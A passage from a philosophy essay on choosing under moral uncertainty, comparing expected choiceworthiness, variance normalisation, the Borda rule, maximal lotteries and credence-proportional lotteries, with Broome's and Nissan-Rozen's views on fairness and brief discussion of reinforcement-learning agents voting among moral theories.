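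MacAskill and colleagues derive a rougher comparison from Peter Singer's argument that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. They use an estimate that saving a child's life through a charity costs about $3,200. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much for a one-in-ten chance of saving the drowning child, but are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. Keeping the money if Singer is right would then be at least ten times as serious a mistake as giving it away if he is wrong, but perhaps not a hundred times as serious. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in Singer's view should therefore give the money, while someone with a credence below 0.01 may be right to keep it.

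This works because both sides agree on how much $3,200 matters to the giver, but many pairs of theories have no such point of agreement. Utilitarians count all gains in welfare equally, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years. Extending a life from 16 years to 25 is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian. Extending one from 64 to 73 is also worth 9 to the utilitarian but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian. The exchange rate is 9 to 1 if we set it by the first case and about 17 to 1 if we set it by the second.

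The other objection is that a theory with extreme values can dominate the average, as the donor's slight credence in eternal damnation did. A defender can reply that ordinary expected value has the same problem when we are uncertain about facts, since a tiny chance of an enormous prize can outweigh everything else, but this reply doesn't solve the problem.

Variance normalisation is a response to both objections. It applies to theories that supply numbers but share no scale. For each theory, one subtracts the mean of its ratings and divides by their standard deviation, so that all the theories have the same spread. One then averages as before. MacAskill and colleagues use ratings like these:

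| | Theory 1 (0.50) | Theory 2 (0.50) | Average of raw ratings | Average after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | −0.30 |
| Y | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0.59 |
| Z | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | −0.30 |

Z wins without normalisation, but only because the second theory's numbers are larger. If the theories are normalised, the winner is Y, which is almost the best option on both theories.

Lockhart earlier suggested equalising the gap between each theory's best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that put nearly everything at one extreme or the other. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.01 in an absolutist view on which all wrong acts are about equally bad, and 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. If we equalise the gaps over all possible choices, a lie on the first view is as bad as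 that agony on the second. So she must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. Normalising the variance shrinks the absolutist view's range, because so many of its ratings lie far from the mean. This method also has a geometrical justification. A theory that rates every option the same has no influence, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory's ratings are from the nearest set of equal ratings.

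But if the person normalises over only the options in front of her, the cycle comes back. With two options, every theory that prefers one of them gives it +1 and the other −1, whatever the original numbers were. Only her credences then matter, so the manager would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their approach can be intransitive across different sets of options. Normalising over all possible options would avoid this, but she would have to list them and decide how much weight to give each.

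### The Borda rule

For theories that only rank options, MacAskill proposes the Borda rule. An option earns one point on each ranking for every option below it. One weights the points by credence and adds them up:

- A: 0.45 × 2 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.15
- B: 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.05
- C: 0.45 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.80

The manager hires A. Each total is also the sum of the applicant's pairwise credences, so A's 1.15 is 0.70 against B plus 0.45 against C. The Borda rule therefore uses the same information as the maximal lottery, but it lets A's large lead over B make up for a narrow loss to C, so the manager has to accept that C is probably better than A.

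If B withdraws, the totals are 0.55 for C and 0.45 for A. C moves from last place to first, although the manager has learned nothing about A or C. Adding an option can also reverse the order of the others, even without a cycle. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.55 that A is better than B and 0.45 that B is better. The Borda rule selects A. Then add an option C that comes last on the first ranking and between B and A on the second. A has 1.10 points and B has 1.45, so the rule selects B, even though A still has a 0.55 chance of being the best of the three and C has none.

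Splitting an option in two can also change which option wins. In a trolley case from MacAskill and colleagues, the winning option is to flick a switch that diverts the trolley. But if the person can flick the switch left or right, and counts these as separate options, doing nothing wins. MacAskill and colleagues respond by weighting options, so that two trivially different ways of doing something can share the weight of one. This deals with copies, but not with C in the hiring example, who is a different applicant.

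MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda rule to methods that always select a Condorcet winner because, under those methods, more confidence in a theory can lead to a choice that is worse according to that theory. They give an example with four options and five rankings.

| Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
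| B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

The Simpson–Kramer method selects the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. It selects D before the change and B afterwards, although the only theory to gain credence ranks D above B. Hervé Moulin proved that every deterministic method that always selects a Condorcet winner has this fault in some cases. The Borda rule avoids this fault, and here it switches from A, which is last in the fifth ranking, to D, which is second.

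This argument does not carry over to the maximal lottery, at least in this example. Before the change, the lottery gives A, B and D probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. Afterwards it gives B, C and D probabilities of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. By the fifth ranking this is an improvement, because 1/7 of the probability has moved from D to C and another 1/7 from A to B, and both moves are to a better option.

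The Borda rule also gives no extra credit to a safe compromise. If Susan knows only how each view ranks her three options, the options tie at one point each. MacAskill and colleagues accept such ties, because preferring the middle option would be a kind of risk aversion, and they take risk neutrality as the default. If the manager's three credences were equal, his applicants would tie too, and he would have to pick one arbitrarily.

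### Challenges to averaging

Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* argues directly against expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues describe him as arguing that one cannot plausibly take moral and factual uncertainty into account at the same time. They reply that he relies on a dominance principle that nobody should accept if they are unsure how risk-averse morality requires them to be.

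A simple case shows how doubt about risk can cause trouble. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories. The first values a gamble at its average outcome, and the second values it at its worst. She can take a gamble on a fair coin or a certain outcome:

| | Heads: theory 1, theory 2 | Tails: theory 1, theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| Certain outcome | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

Whichever way the coin lands, the gamble's outcome has an expected choiceworthiness of 5, compared with 4 for the certain outcome. But the gamble as a whole is worth 5 on the first theory and 0 on the second, for an average of 2.5, so the certain outcome is the better choice. She has to give up either the average or the principle that an act is better if its result is better however the coin lands. Giving up the principle seems reasonable here, because the gamble's value on the second theory depends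 on the spread between heads and tails, which is missed when each is evaluated separately. However, expected choiceworthiness then loses one of the attractions of ordinary expected utility.

In *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, Côté (2023) argues more sweepingly that, on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and any account of how to decide under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. The first conclusion threatens the averaging rule in particular, but the second applies equally to the lotteries, so it is no reason to switch to them. A defender of averaging could try to limit the theories she considers, which is easier for a manager with three views than for someone who wants a rule covering every possible theory.

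### Votes among theories in simulated trolley problems

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Ecoffet and Lehman tested two deterministic voting schemes on software agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agents moved around a small grid where a trolley was heading towards one to ten people. An agent could divert it towards one bystander by standing on a switch. The utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, and the deontological theory counted only harm the agent caused.

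Under Nash voting, each theory had a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the agent took the action with the largest credence-weighted total. Ecoffet and Lehman trained a separate network to vote for each theory. In a single trolley problem, both networks learned to use all their votes on their first choice, so the theory with the higher credence won no matter how many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the networks learned to save votes for the second if the stakes in the first were low.

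Variance voting, which uses normalised ratings instead of strategic votes, responded to the number of people even in a single problem. It could do so because Ecoffet and Lehman normalised each theory over the range of situations the agent might meet, not separately for each situation.

A second experiment offered a compromise:

| | Push a large man onto the track | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
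|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian rating | −1 | −2 | minus the number on the track |
| Deontological rating | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Agents using Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, though they occasionally did when the networks were trained without information about which theory they were voting against. Agents using variance voting diverted it whenever the two credences were fairly close.

In the third experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the original problem, with a rating of −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. No agent chose it, but under variance voting its presence changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, a problem Nash voting did not have. The cause is the same as in the Borda example. With five people on the track, and if these three outcomes are the only options, the utilitarian preference for diverting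 is worth 0.03 after normalisation and the deontological preference against it is worth 0.22.

The experiments are best read as illustrations, because the networks were tiny, and Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant only once and chose the moral ratings themselves. They hoped others would study more realistic settings and agents that revise their own credences. In 2025, Maura-Rivero and colleagues instead proposed applying voting rules to people's preferences between a language model's responses.

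Ecoffet and Lehman also give a reason not to let such agents draw lots. An unlucky draw, like the one that would kill George, becomes almost certain if an agent draws often enough. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.001 favours an action that almost every other theory condemns as a catastrophe, such as shutting down the internet forever. An agent that follows the credence-proportional rule and draws at every step has a 63% chance of taking that action within 1,000 steps. It could draw once before deployment and keep to the result, but many developers might each make their own draw, and an agent would have to draw again whenever its credences changed. The objection doesn't apply to the maximal lottery, which gives no probability to an action that loses to every other.

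## Whether a lottery can be better than every option in it

The objections so far concern the likely results of a draw. Another objection is that nobody could rationally prefer a lottery to every option in it, because this would violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose the manager has only two applicants for the job, A and B, and considers tossing a coin to choose between them.

| Act | Heads | Tails |
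|---|---|---|
| Hire A | A | A |
| Hire B | B | B |
| Toss the coin | A | B |

If the coin lands heads, the manager hires A whether he tosses the coin or simply chooses A, so he should ignore heads when he compares these two options. If he prefers the toss to hiring A, he must prefer B to A when the coin lands tails. By the same reasoning, if he prefers the toss to hiring B, he must prefer A to B when the coin lands heads. He could hold both preferences only if the coin affected which applicant was better, and it doesn't. The objection depends on this assumption as well as the sure-thing principle. If he prefers A to B, he must rank the toss between them, and if he is indifferent between A and B, he must also be indifferent between the toss and either applicant.

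The claim that a lottery can't be better than every option in it is hard to accept in some cases. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, many people think that a doctor should toss a coin and that simply giving the kidney to one of them would be worse.

### Diamond's answer and Broome's

Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) used this kind of case against the economist John Harsanyi. Henning's *From Choice to Chance?* summarises the dispute. Harsanyi had proved that if individuals and an impartial observer satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the observer respects unanimous preferences, then the observer's preferences must follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. One of those axioms, independence, plays the same role as the sure-thing principle. It implies that a doctor who is indifferent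 between the two patients must be indifferent between tossing a coin and choosing one of them directly. Diamond thought she should prefer the toss because it gives the other patient a "fair shake", so he rejected the axiom for social preferences. Harsanyi replied that she should be indifferent.

But Diamond's reason for preferring the toss also suggests a way to keep the principle, and Broome takes it. If fairness matters, a patient getting the kidney after a fair toss is a morally different outcome from the same patient getting it because the doctor picked her. The toss and the direct choice then have no outcome in common, so the doctor has no shared outcome to ignore. Broome's answer relies on the finer description of outcomes that Maurice used to defend his preferences, and on Broome's condition that a difference between outcomes counts only if it can justify a preference.

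This answer conflicts with an assumption of Savage's theorem, that any outcome could occur in any state. The assumption requires an act that leads to "the first patient gets the kidney by a coin toss" however the coin lands. No such act is possible, because a procedure that always selects the first patient is not a coin toss. Nissan-Rozen points out that we can then no longer use the theorem to derive a numerical scale of goodness from the doctor's preferences. Broome accepts this because the assumption is made for mathematical reasons and is not a requirement of rationality. Nissan-Rozen adds that a theorem Richard Bradley published in 2007 avoids the problem, so the difficulty may be smaller than it first seemed.

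### Broome's theory of fairness

Broome still has to explain why the toss is fairer. In *Fairness* (1990) he begins with claims. A person has a claim to a good when the reason for giving it to her is a duty owed to her. In *The Fairness of Lotteries*, Veldhuijzen (2022) imagines a patient, Anne, a lawyer who has helped many poor people for free. The help she would give future clients is a reason to save her, but on Broome's definition it strengthens her claim only if the doctor owes it to Anne herself to take it into account.

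Broome holds that fairness requires claims to be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Equal claims require equal satisfaction, stronger claims require more, and weaker claims still require some. This requirement is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get the same amount, even if they get nothing. A doctor who threw the kidney away would therefore treat both patients with perfect fairness. Throwing it away would still be wrong, because she could have saved a life and fairness is only one consideration. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, rejects this part of the theory and denies that fairness is only a matter of relative satisfaction.

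When the good cannot be divided, the doctor can satisfy both claims equally only by wasting it. Broome proposes giving each patient an equal chance of receiving it, which he calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. If the claims are unequal, the chances should be unequal too. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, describes this as a weighted lottery. If one patient's claim were twice as strong as the other's, their chances would be two thirds and one third. Critics reply that the weights are almost impossible to work out.

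Henning denies that a chance of getting a good is a substitute for the good itself. Suppose several hungry people are competing for one can of food. If the organisers hand out can openers before deciding who gets the can, everyone has a reason to take one. But nobody has a reason to prefer this procedure to one that gives the winner the can and an opener together, and the openers would not partly satisfy the losers. Henning thinks chances are like the openers. Suppose a rescuer will either toss a coin between you and someone else or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. If you think the name is equally likely to be yours, your prospects are the same either way, and you have no reason to give anything up for the toss.

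If Henning is right, Broome has no extra fairness to include in the outcome, and Harsanyi's indifference may be correct. Henning's example is persuasive about what a patient should want for her own sake, but it doesn't settle whether the rescuer treats both people equally, which could depend on who wrote the name and why. Henning answers that a rescuer can be impartial without a lottery, for example by saving whoever blinks next. He also asks whether a lifeboat captain who has no coin and simply picks someone has done anything wrong. It is hard to say that he has, so a lottery is at most one way of treating people fairly.

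### Whether moral theories have claims

The credence-proportional rule resembles Broome's weighted lottery, with credences in place of claims. But a claim is a duty owed to someone, and it is hard to see how anyone could owe a duty to a moral theory. Ignoring a theory does not harm it. If the theory is true, the person who ignores it wrongs the people it is about, and if it is false, she had no reason to follow it.

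According to Veldhuijzen, Broome uses a choice between restaurants to distinguish fairness from mere tie-breaking. Someone might toss a coin to avoid standing in the street forever, but not to be fair to the restaurants. Moral theories seem to be like the restaurants in this respect. A theory with a credence of 0.25 may deserve to be taken seriously, but only in the sense that the evidence supports it to that degree, and the person has already recognised this by giving it that credence.

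The manager's applicants are people, so they may have claims. If he owes all three equal consideration, and their claims are equally strong, Broome's theory would support giving each of them a one-third chance. These chances differ from both the credence-proportional probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the maximal lottery's 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Fairness to the applicants could justify a lottery, but not setting its probabilities by the manager's credences in moral views, unless those views disagreed about how strong the applicants' claims were.

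### Nissan-Rozen's answer

Nissan-Rozen keeps the sure-thing principle and assigns no extra value to fairness. When there are only two options, his account gives the same result as the principle. The manager has a credence of 0.70 that A is better than B, so he also has a credence of 0.70 that A is better than the toss, and 0.70 that the toss is better than B.

In a cycle of three applicants, the draw may select B, who is probably worse than A, or C, who is probably better. In the maximal lottery these possibilities balance exactly, so the lottery only ties with each applicant.

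No lottery can be more likely than not to be better than each option in it. If we multiply the lottery's average margin over each option by that option's probability and add the results, we get the lottery's margin over an independent copy of itself. That margin is 0, so the margins over the options cannot all be positive. The manager's reason to draw lots is therefore that C is probably better than A, while nothing is probably better than the lottery, and not that the lottery is better than hiring A.

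This works only because his preferences are not transitive. He is indifferent between the lottery and C, and prefers B to C, yet he does not prefer B to the lottery. Nissan-Rozen argues that the manager loses nothing by this, because his cyclic preferences already prevented him from describing his choices as maximising some quantity, whereas Broome's doctor loses that ability.

He also argues that Broome's theory is incomplete without an account of how to compare claims. Suppose that i is a better candidate for a kidney than j in every respect, and j is better than k. But k needs a kidney only because he gave one to i, and the two signed a contract that k would come first if they ever competed for one. It seems, and all three patients agree, that i has a stronger claim than j, j than k, and k than i. No single scale can represent these judgements, so there are no proportions for Broome's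 rule to use.

Broome could reply that the contract is a debt i owes to k, which does not bind the doctor. That may be right, but a doctor who was unsure about it would still have conflicting judgements, and under Nissan-Rozen's rule she would choose by lottery. Nissan-Rozen claims only that uncertainty about what to do is the natural response to such a case, not that the strength of claims is really cyclic.

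### Equal and slightly unequal claims

The two accounts also differ when there is no cycle.

| Case | Broome | Nissan-Rozen |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients are alike in every relevant way | An even lottery is better than choosing either patient | The doctor may use a lottery, but it is no better than choosing |
| One patient has a slightly better chance of a successful operation | A lottery is better if the difference is small enough | The doctor should choose that patient |

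Nissan-Rozen admits that most people's intuitions favour Broome in the first case, but he argues that anyone who agrees with Broome there will have trouble with the second. If fairness adds value to a lottery between identical patients, it should still add value when one patient's chance is very slightly better, and if the difference is small enough, that value will outweigh it.

Suppose the operation would succeed with a probability of 0.81 for one patient and 0.80 for the other, and doctors face 200 such pairs. They can expect 162 successes if they always choose the better candidate and 161 if they toss a coin each time. Nissan-Rozen asks whether any amount of fairness could make up for the lost life.

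Repeating the lottery makes the loss more vivid but doesn't change the trade-off. Each lottery lowers the expected number of successes by 0.005 and gives a weaker candidate an even chance of treatment instead of none. Over 200 cases, the expected loss is one success, and 200 people get that chance. Someone who thinks the exchange is worthwhile once has no obvious reason to reject it when it happens 200 times. The example is a problem mainly for people who had not noticed that fairness can require giving up some expected successes. Veldhuijzen discusses a similar objection by Hugh Lazenby, who doubts both that a lottery's fairness can outweigh a loss of goodness and that slightly weaker claims deserve some satisfaction.

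One could also say that fairness matters only when the patients are exactly equal. Nissan-Rozen calls this the least unattractive way to keep both intuitions, though he admits it is artificial. A lottery would lose its value if one patient's chance were better by even one in a million. Saunders's suggestion that lotteries resolve ties between competing claims fits this position better than Broome's weighted lotteries do.

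Nissan-Rozen's account is more convincing in his case of ten patients, where the doctor's judgements about i, j and k form a cycle but she is certain that each of these three is a better choice than any of the other seven. If Broome's theory recommends a lottery here, all ten must have a chance, because all ten have claims. Nissan-Rozen imagines one of the seven complaining that he had no chance. The doctor can tell him that she was sure someone else should have the kidney. She cannot say this to k if she chooses i, because she thinks k is probably the better choice.

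### After the draw

The maximal lottery gets the manager out of his cycle only if he keeps to the result. If it selects C, he still has a credence of 0.75 that B is better, so he needs a reason not to hire B instead.

He can see the problem before the draw. He could plan to replace whoever it selects with the applicant who is probably better, so that A gives way to C, B to A, and C to B. If he compares this plan with the lottery draw by draw, his credence that the plan is better is

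0.50 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.645

The supposedly unbeaten lottery loses to the plan. The proof that nothing beats it covers only single options and lotteries with separate draws, but the plan depends on the lottery's own draw. Nissan-Rozen himself shows that any such lottery forms a cycle with two further acts. He points out that those acts are not lotteries over the original options, and that if they were available too, some lottery over the larger set would be unbeaten. But that lottery would have its own draw, and if the manager could respond to the result, he could beat the lottery with a new plan.

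The manager could avoid all this by committing himself to the result in advance, for instance by having a colleague make the draw and send the winner a contract. Henning observes that some such commitment is part of what makes a draw a lottery. A coin may have a 50% chance of landing heads, but tossing it does not give anyone a 50% chance of the good if the authorities might ignore the result. Similarly, a manager who would always replace C with B never gave C a 0.40 chance of the job.

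This explains why the result has to be binding, but it doesn't give a manager who is free to switch a reason not to. An agreement with the applicants would give him one. In Henning's example, two people with equal claims to use a car agree to toss a coin for it. The loser then no longer has an equal claim, because the agreement has changed what each is entitled to. If the applicants had agreed to the draw, hiring B would wrong C, and the manager's credence that hiring B is better might fall below one half. But if he draws lots alone, nobody's claims change, and he can release himself from a promise he made only to himself.

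He might instead say that the procedure has value. Hiring C after a fair draw would then be a different outcome from hiring C directly, and hiring B would mean overriding the draw. His credence of 0.75 comes from the two moral views that rank B above C, and it does not apply to the choice between following the draw and overriding it. If, on at least one of those views, respecting the draw mattered more than the difference between B and C, hiring C would be more likely than not to be the better choice.

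This reply is plausible when the losers are people who might resent being passed over, but it relies on Broome's solution, whereas Nissan-Rozen's argument was supposed to work without any extra value. The reply also doesn't help someone whose cycle concerns only her own life, because she treats nobody unfairly if she ignores the result of her own coin toss.

Nissan-Rozen answers such complaints by saying that any switch would be open to the same complaint. If B objects that she is probably better than C, the manager can reply that A is probably better than B, and that C is probably better than A.

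But the manager could have given B the same answer if he had hired C directly, without a lottery. Nissan-Rozen can reply that in that case the manager had an unbeaten alternative, the lottery, and should have taken it. But if the manager can still hold another lottery after the draw, he has that alternative again. The rule against choosing an act that another act is likely to beat would then forbid him to hire A, B or C, and permit only another draw. If he applied the rule afresh each time, he would never hire anyone. He therefore has to apply it once, to the whole procedure, and keep to the result.

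The credence-proportional rule is harder to defend, because it recommends a lottery even when there is no cycle. If only A and B apply, it selects B with a probability of 0.30. If B is drawn, the manager still has a credence of 0.70 that A is better, and if he switches to A, no other applicant has a better case. The maximal lottery avoids this problem because it gives A the job without a draw.

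## Which lottery: matching credences or remaining unbeaten

Someone who settles a moral choice by lottery still has to set the probabilities. Most results that distinguish the two rules come from voting theory, and some matter less when the "voters" are one person's credences.

### Compromise options

Suppose a person is choosing between A, M and C. She has a credence of 0.4 in a view that ranks them A, M, C from best to worst, 0.4 in a view that ranks them C, M, A, and 0.2 in views that put M first. Her credence that M is better than A is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and her credence that M is better than C is also 0.6. The maximal lottery therefore selects M with certainty. The credence-proportional rule gives M a probability of only 0.2, and A and C 0.4 each. Under that rule, she has a 0.4 chance of ending up with the option the true view ranks last, while under the maximal lottery she has no chance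 of this, because no view ranks M last.

Whether M is a good compromise depends on how close it comes to each view's top option. Suppose each of the two larger views assigns 1 to its top option, 0 to its bottom option, and u to M. The credence-proportional lottery is then worth 0.4 + 0.2u on both views, so M for certain is better on them if u is above 0.5. If u is 0.9, the lottery is worth 0.58, and M is better on every view. If u is 0.1, the lottery is worth 0.42 and is better than M on the two larger views, which have a combined credence of 0.8. The maximal lottery selects M in both cases because it uses only the rankings.

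If she has only the rankings, the case for M is stronger. On each of the two larger views, the draw is as likely to be better than M as worse. On the remaining views, it can only be worse. In *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of voting rules that use lotteries, Brandt (2017) calls a rule efficient in this sense if it never selects a lottery when another is more likely to give the better result on some views and less likely to on none. Maximal lotteries always meet this condition, but random dictatorship can fail it, as it does here.

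In the hiring example, the credence-proportional lottery loses to simply hiring A. Its average margin over A is

0.45 × 0 + 0.30 × (−0.40) + 0.25 × 0.10 = −0.095

so the manager has a credence of about 0.55 that A is better than the draw. The lottery does beat B, by 0.055, and C, by 0.105.

The maximal lottery ties with each applicant, so it also ties with the credence-proportional lottery, which is a mixture of them. Its only advantage here is that the manager cannot name an alternative that is probably better, whereas he can name A if the credence-proportional lottery is used. If C withdraws, the maximal lottery hires A for certain, which beats the credence-proportional lottery.

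### Honest reporting

Random dictatorship has the advantage of being strategy-proof, which almost no other voting rule is. A rule is strategy-proof if a voter can never obtain a lottery with a higher expected value for her by reporting a false ranking, whatever numerical values lie behind her true one. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of procedures in which either a single voter's ballot determines the outcome or only a fixed pair of options can win. Random dictatorship, which draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice, mixes procedures of the first kind. Drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them mixes procedures of the second kind.

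Now suppose there are at least three options, and the rule must never select an option if every voter prefers the same alternative. This rules out procedures limited to a fixed pair, since everyone might prefer a third option to both. Each remaining procedure depends on one voter and must select her favourite, because all the others might share her ranking. The rule must therefore draw a voter and adopt her first choice. If it treats all voters alike, it is random dictatorship. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.

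It follows that no strategy-proof rule always selects a Condorcet winner, as Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. Voters can therefore sometimes gain by lying under the maximal lottery. Suppose that, among the hundred voters who match the manager's credences, one of the 30 who rank the applicants B, C, A reports C, B, A instead.

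| Applicant | Her true ranking | Maximal lottery if honest | Maximal lottery if she lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | First | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| C | Second | 0.400 | 0.408 |
| A | Last | 0.500 | 0.490 |

Her lie reduces B's majority over C, and A's probability falls with that majority. Both applicants she prefers to A become more likely, so she benefits under any utilities consistent with her ranking. Under random dictatorship, the same lie would move 0.01 of probability from her favourite to her second choice, so she would be worse off.

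Brandl and colleagues note that nobody can manipulate a maximal lottery when there is a Condorcet winner. This holds if a single voter manipulates only to get a result that is more likely to be better for her than worse, but it fails under Gibbard's stricter standard. Suppose three voters rank the options B, A, C; A, B, C; and C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner. If the first voter reports B, C, A, she creates a cycle, and each option gets a probability of one third. She is as likely to get something worse than A as something better, but she gains on average if she values A below the midpoint between B and C.

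Gibbard disliked the rules his theorem permits. He called drawing a ballot from a hat unattractive, and concluded that a voting rule can be strategy-proof only if it has serious defects elsewhere. In a second corollary, he showed that random dictatorship can produce a lottery that every voter would exchange for a guaranteed compromise, as with M when u is 0.9. Only a rule that gives one fixed voter all the power avoids this without encouraging voters to lie. Brandt sees the result more positively, because random dictatorship, unlike an ordinary dictatorship, treats every voter equally.

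The theorem also assumes that nobody is indifferent between options, but many moral views permit several. The repair described earlier draws a second theory to choose among the options the first one permits. Voting theorists call this random serial dictatorship. According to Brandt, it remains strategy-proof but can return a lottery that is worse for everyone than some other lottery, whatever utilities underlie their rankings. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under much weaker versions of strategy-proofness.

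The need for honest reporting is a poor reason for one person choosing alone to prefer the credence-proportional rule. Newberry and Ord remark that the delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they do not misrepresent their preferences. The manager could still deceive himself about his credences to help an applicant he likes, but he could just as easily ignore the result of the draw. Gibbard's theorem matters more when the rankings come from other people, such as the members of a hospital ethics committee.

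The lying voter example is still awkward for the maximal lottery, because it is another case where evidence against an applicant raises that applicant's probability of being chosen. If the manager moves 0.01 of his credence from the ranking B, C, A to the ranking C, B, A, the maximal lottery raises B's probability, while the credence-proportional rule lowers it from 0.30 to 0.29.

The two rules differ in a similar way when credence in a whole view rises. Under the credence-proportional rule, the new lottery is always at least as good by that view as the old one, whatever numbers the view assigns. Brandt's survey gives a weaker guarantee for maximal lotteries: by that view, the option the new lottery picks is at least as likely to be better than the old lottery's pick as to be worse. With four or more options, no rule that always selects a Condorcet winner can offer the stronger guarantee.

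### Merged groups and cloned options

The main argument for the maximal lottery as a voting rule is a theorem by Brandl and colleagues about two kinds of consistency. The first is that if two separate groups of voters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group should accept it too. The second concerns clones, which are options that stand next to each other in every voter's ranking. Adding a clone of one option should not change the probabilities of the others, and the clones should divide their joint probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

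Under mild technical conditions, the maximal lottery is the only rule that meets both requirements. No rule that avoids lotteries except to break ties meets both. The original proof used shares of an electorate. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extended the proof to elections with a definite number of voters and weakened one of the technical conditions.

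To apply the first requirement to one person, suppose the manager consults two colleagues with different credences. A lottery that is unbeaten on each colleague's credences is also unbeaten on any average of them, because averaging the credences averages the margins. The credence-proportional rule also meets this requirement.

The requirement helps explain why the maximal lottery uses plain margins, which Nissan-Rozen's story about the kidney left unexplained. Kreweras's original version counted only which option wins each comparison, so it would give the three applicants one third each. Fishburn allowed other functions of the margins, such as their cubes, which would give A about 0.66, B 0.005 and C 0.34. Brandl and colleagues show that cubed margins violate the requirement about merged groups, but only when there are at least four options, so the requirement doesn't rule out cubed margins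 for three applicants.

As an example of clones, suppose C could start work on Monday or Tuesday. Monday is slightly better on the first two views, and Tuesday is slightly better on the third, which ranks C first.

| Rule | A | B | C from Monday | C from Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence-proportional rule | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Maximal lottery | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |

Under both lotteries, A and B keep the probabilities they had before. The Borda rule doesn't guarantee this, which is why splitting "flick the switch" into two options changed its answer in the trolley case. The two lotteries divide C's share differently. The credence-proportional rule gives all of it to Tuesday, because only the view that ranks C first affects the division, even though the manager has a credence of 0.75 that Monday is better. If the two starting dates were the only options, the same rule would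 give Monday a probability of 0.75. This inconsistency is why random dictatorship fails the full requirement about clones.

A defender of proportionality can accept the inconsistency. If the manager draws the third view and intends to follow it, he has some reason to follow it when choosing the starting date too. Both rules satisfy the most important part of the requirement, which is that adding clones doesn't change the probabilities of the other options.

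Brandl and colleagues also prove a second version of the theorem, which is more useful for comparing the rules. It requires only that adding clones of an option not change the other options' probabilities, but it adds the condition that the rule select a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. The maximal lottery is again the only rule that qualifies, and random dictatorship fails only the added condition. The theorem therefore cannot persuade defenders of proportionality, who think a person should sometimes pass over an option that is probably better than each alternative.

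Some of the original motivation is also missing when one person decides. Brandl and colleagues want to stop a central planner from dividing up the voters or adding variants of an option to get a particular result, and the manager faces no such planner. Protection against clones is still valuable to him because he has no principled way to decide how finely to divide his options. It also matters when a language model generates the options. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the same answer may then appear in many paraphrases, and their number depends on the sampling as much as on anyone's preferences.

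### Minorities and small changes in credence

With two options, the maximal lottery is as sensitive to small changes in credence as My Favourite Theory. If a view has a credence of 0.49, the maximal lottery never selects the option it favours, whereas the credence-proportional rule selects that option with probability 0.49. Brandl and colleagues describe these two rules as the natural extremes among the lottery rules that meet their basic conditions for two options.

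Brandt presents the choice between the two lotteries as a trade-off. Proportionality protects minorities from the tyranny of the majority, but it can produce a result that most voters oppose. It also satisfies fewer people on average, for the same mathematical reason that matching is less accurate. If two of three voters prefer A, a proportional lottery satisfies 5/9 of voters on average, while always choosing A satisfies 2/3.

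More options do not necessarily help minority views under the maximal lottery. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, the lottery gave fewer than four options on average any chance of being chosen, even when there were 30.

The maximal lottery's probabilities can also change abruptly when a small shift in credence creates or breaks a cycle. Suppose the manager's credences in his three views are 0.499, 0.300 and 0.201, and he then moves 0.002 from the third view to the first.

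| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery before | 0.598 | 0.002 | 0.400 |
| Maximal lottery after | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credence-proportional rule before | 0.499 | 0.300 | 0.201 |
| Credence-proportional rule after | 0.501 | 0.300 | 0.199 |

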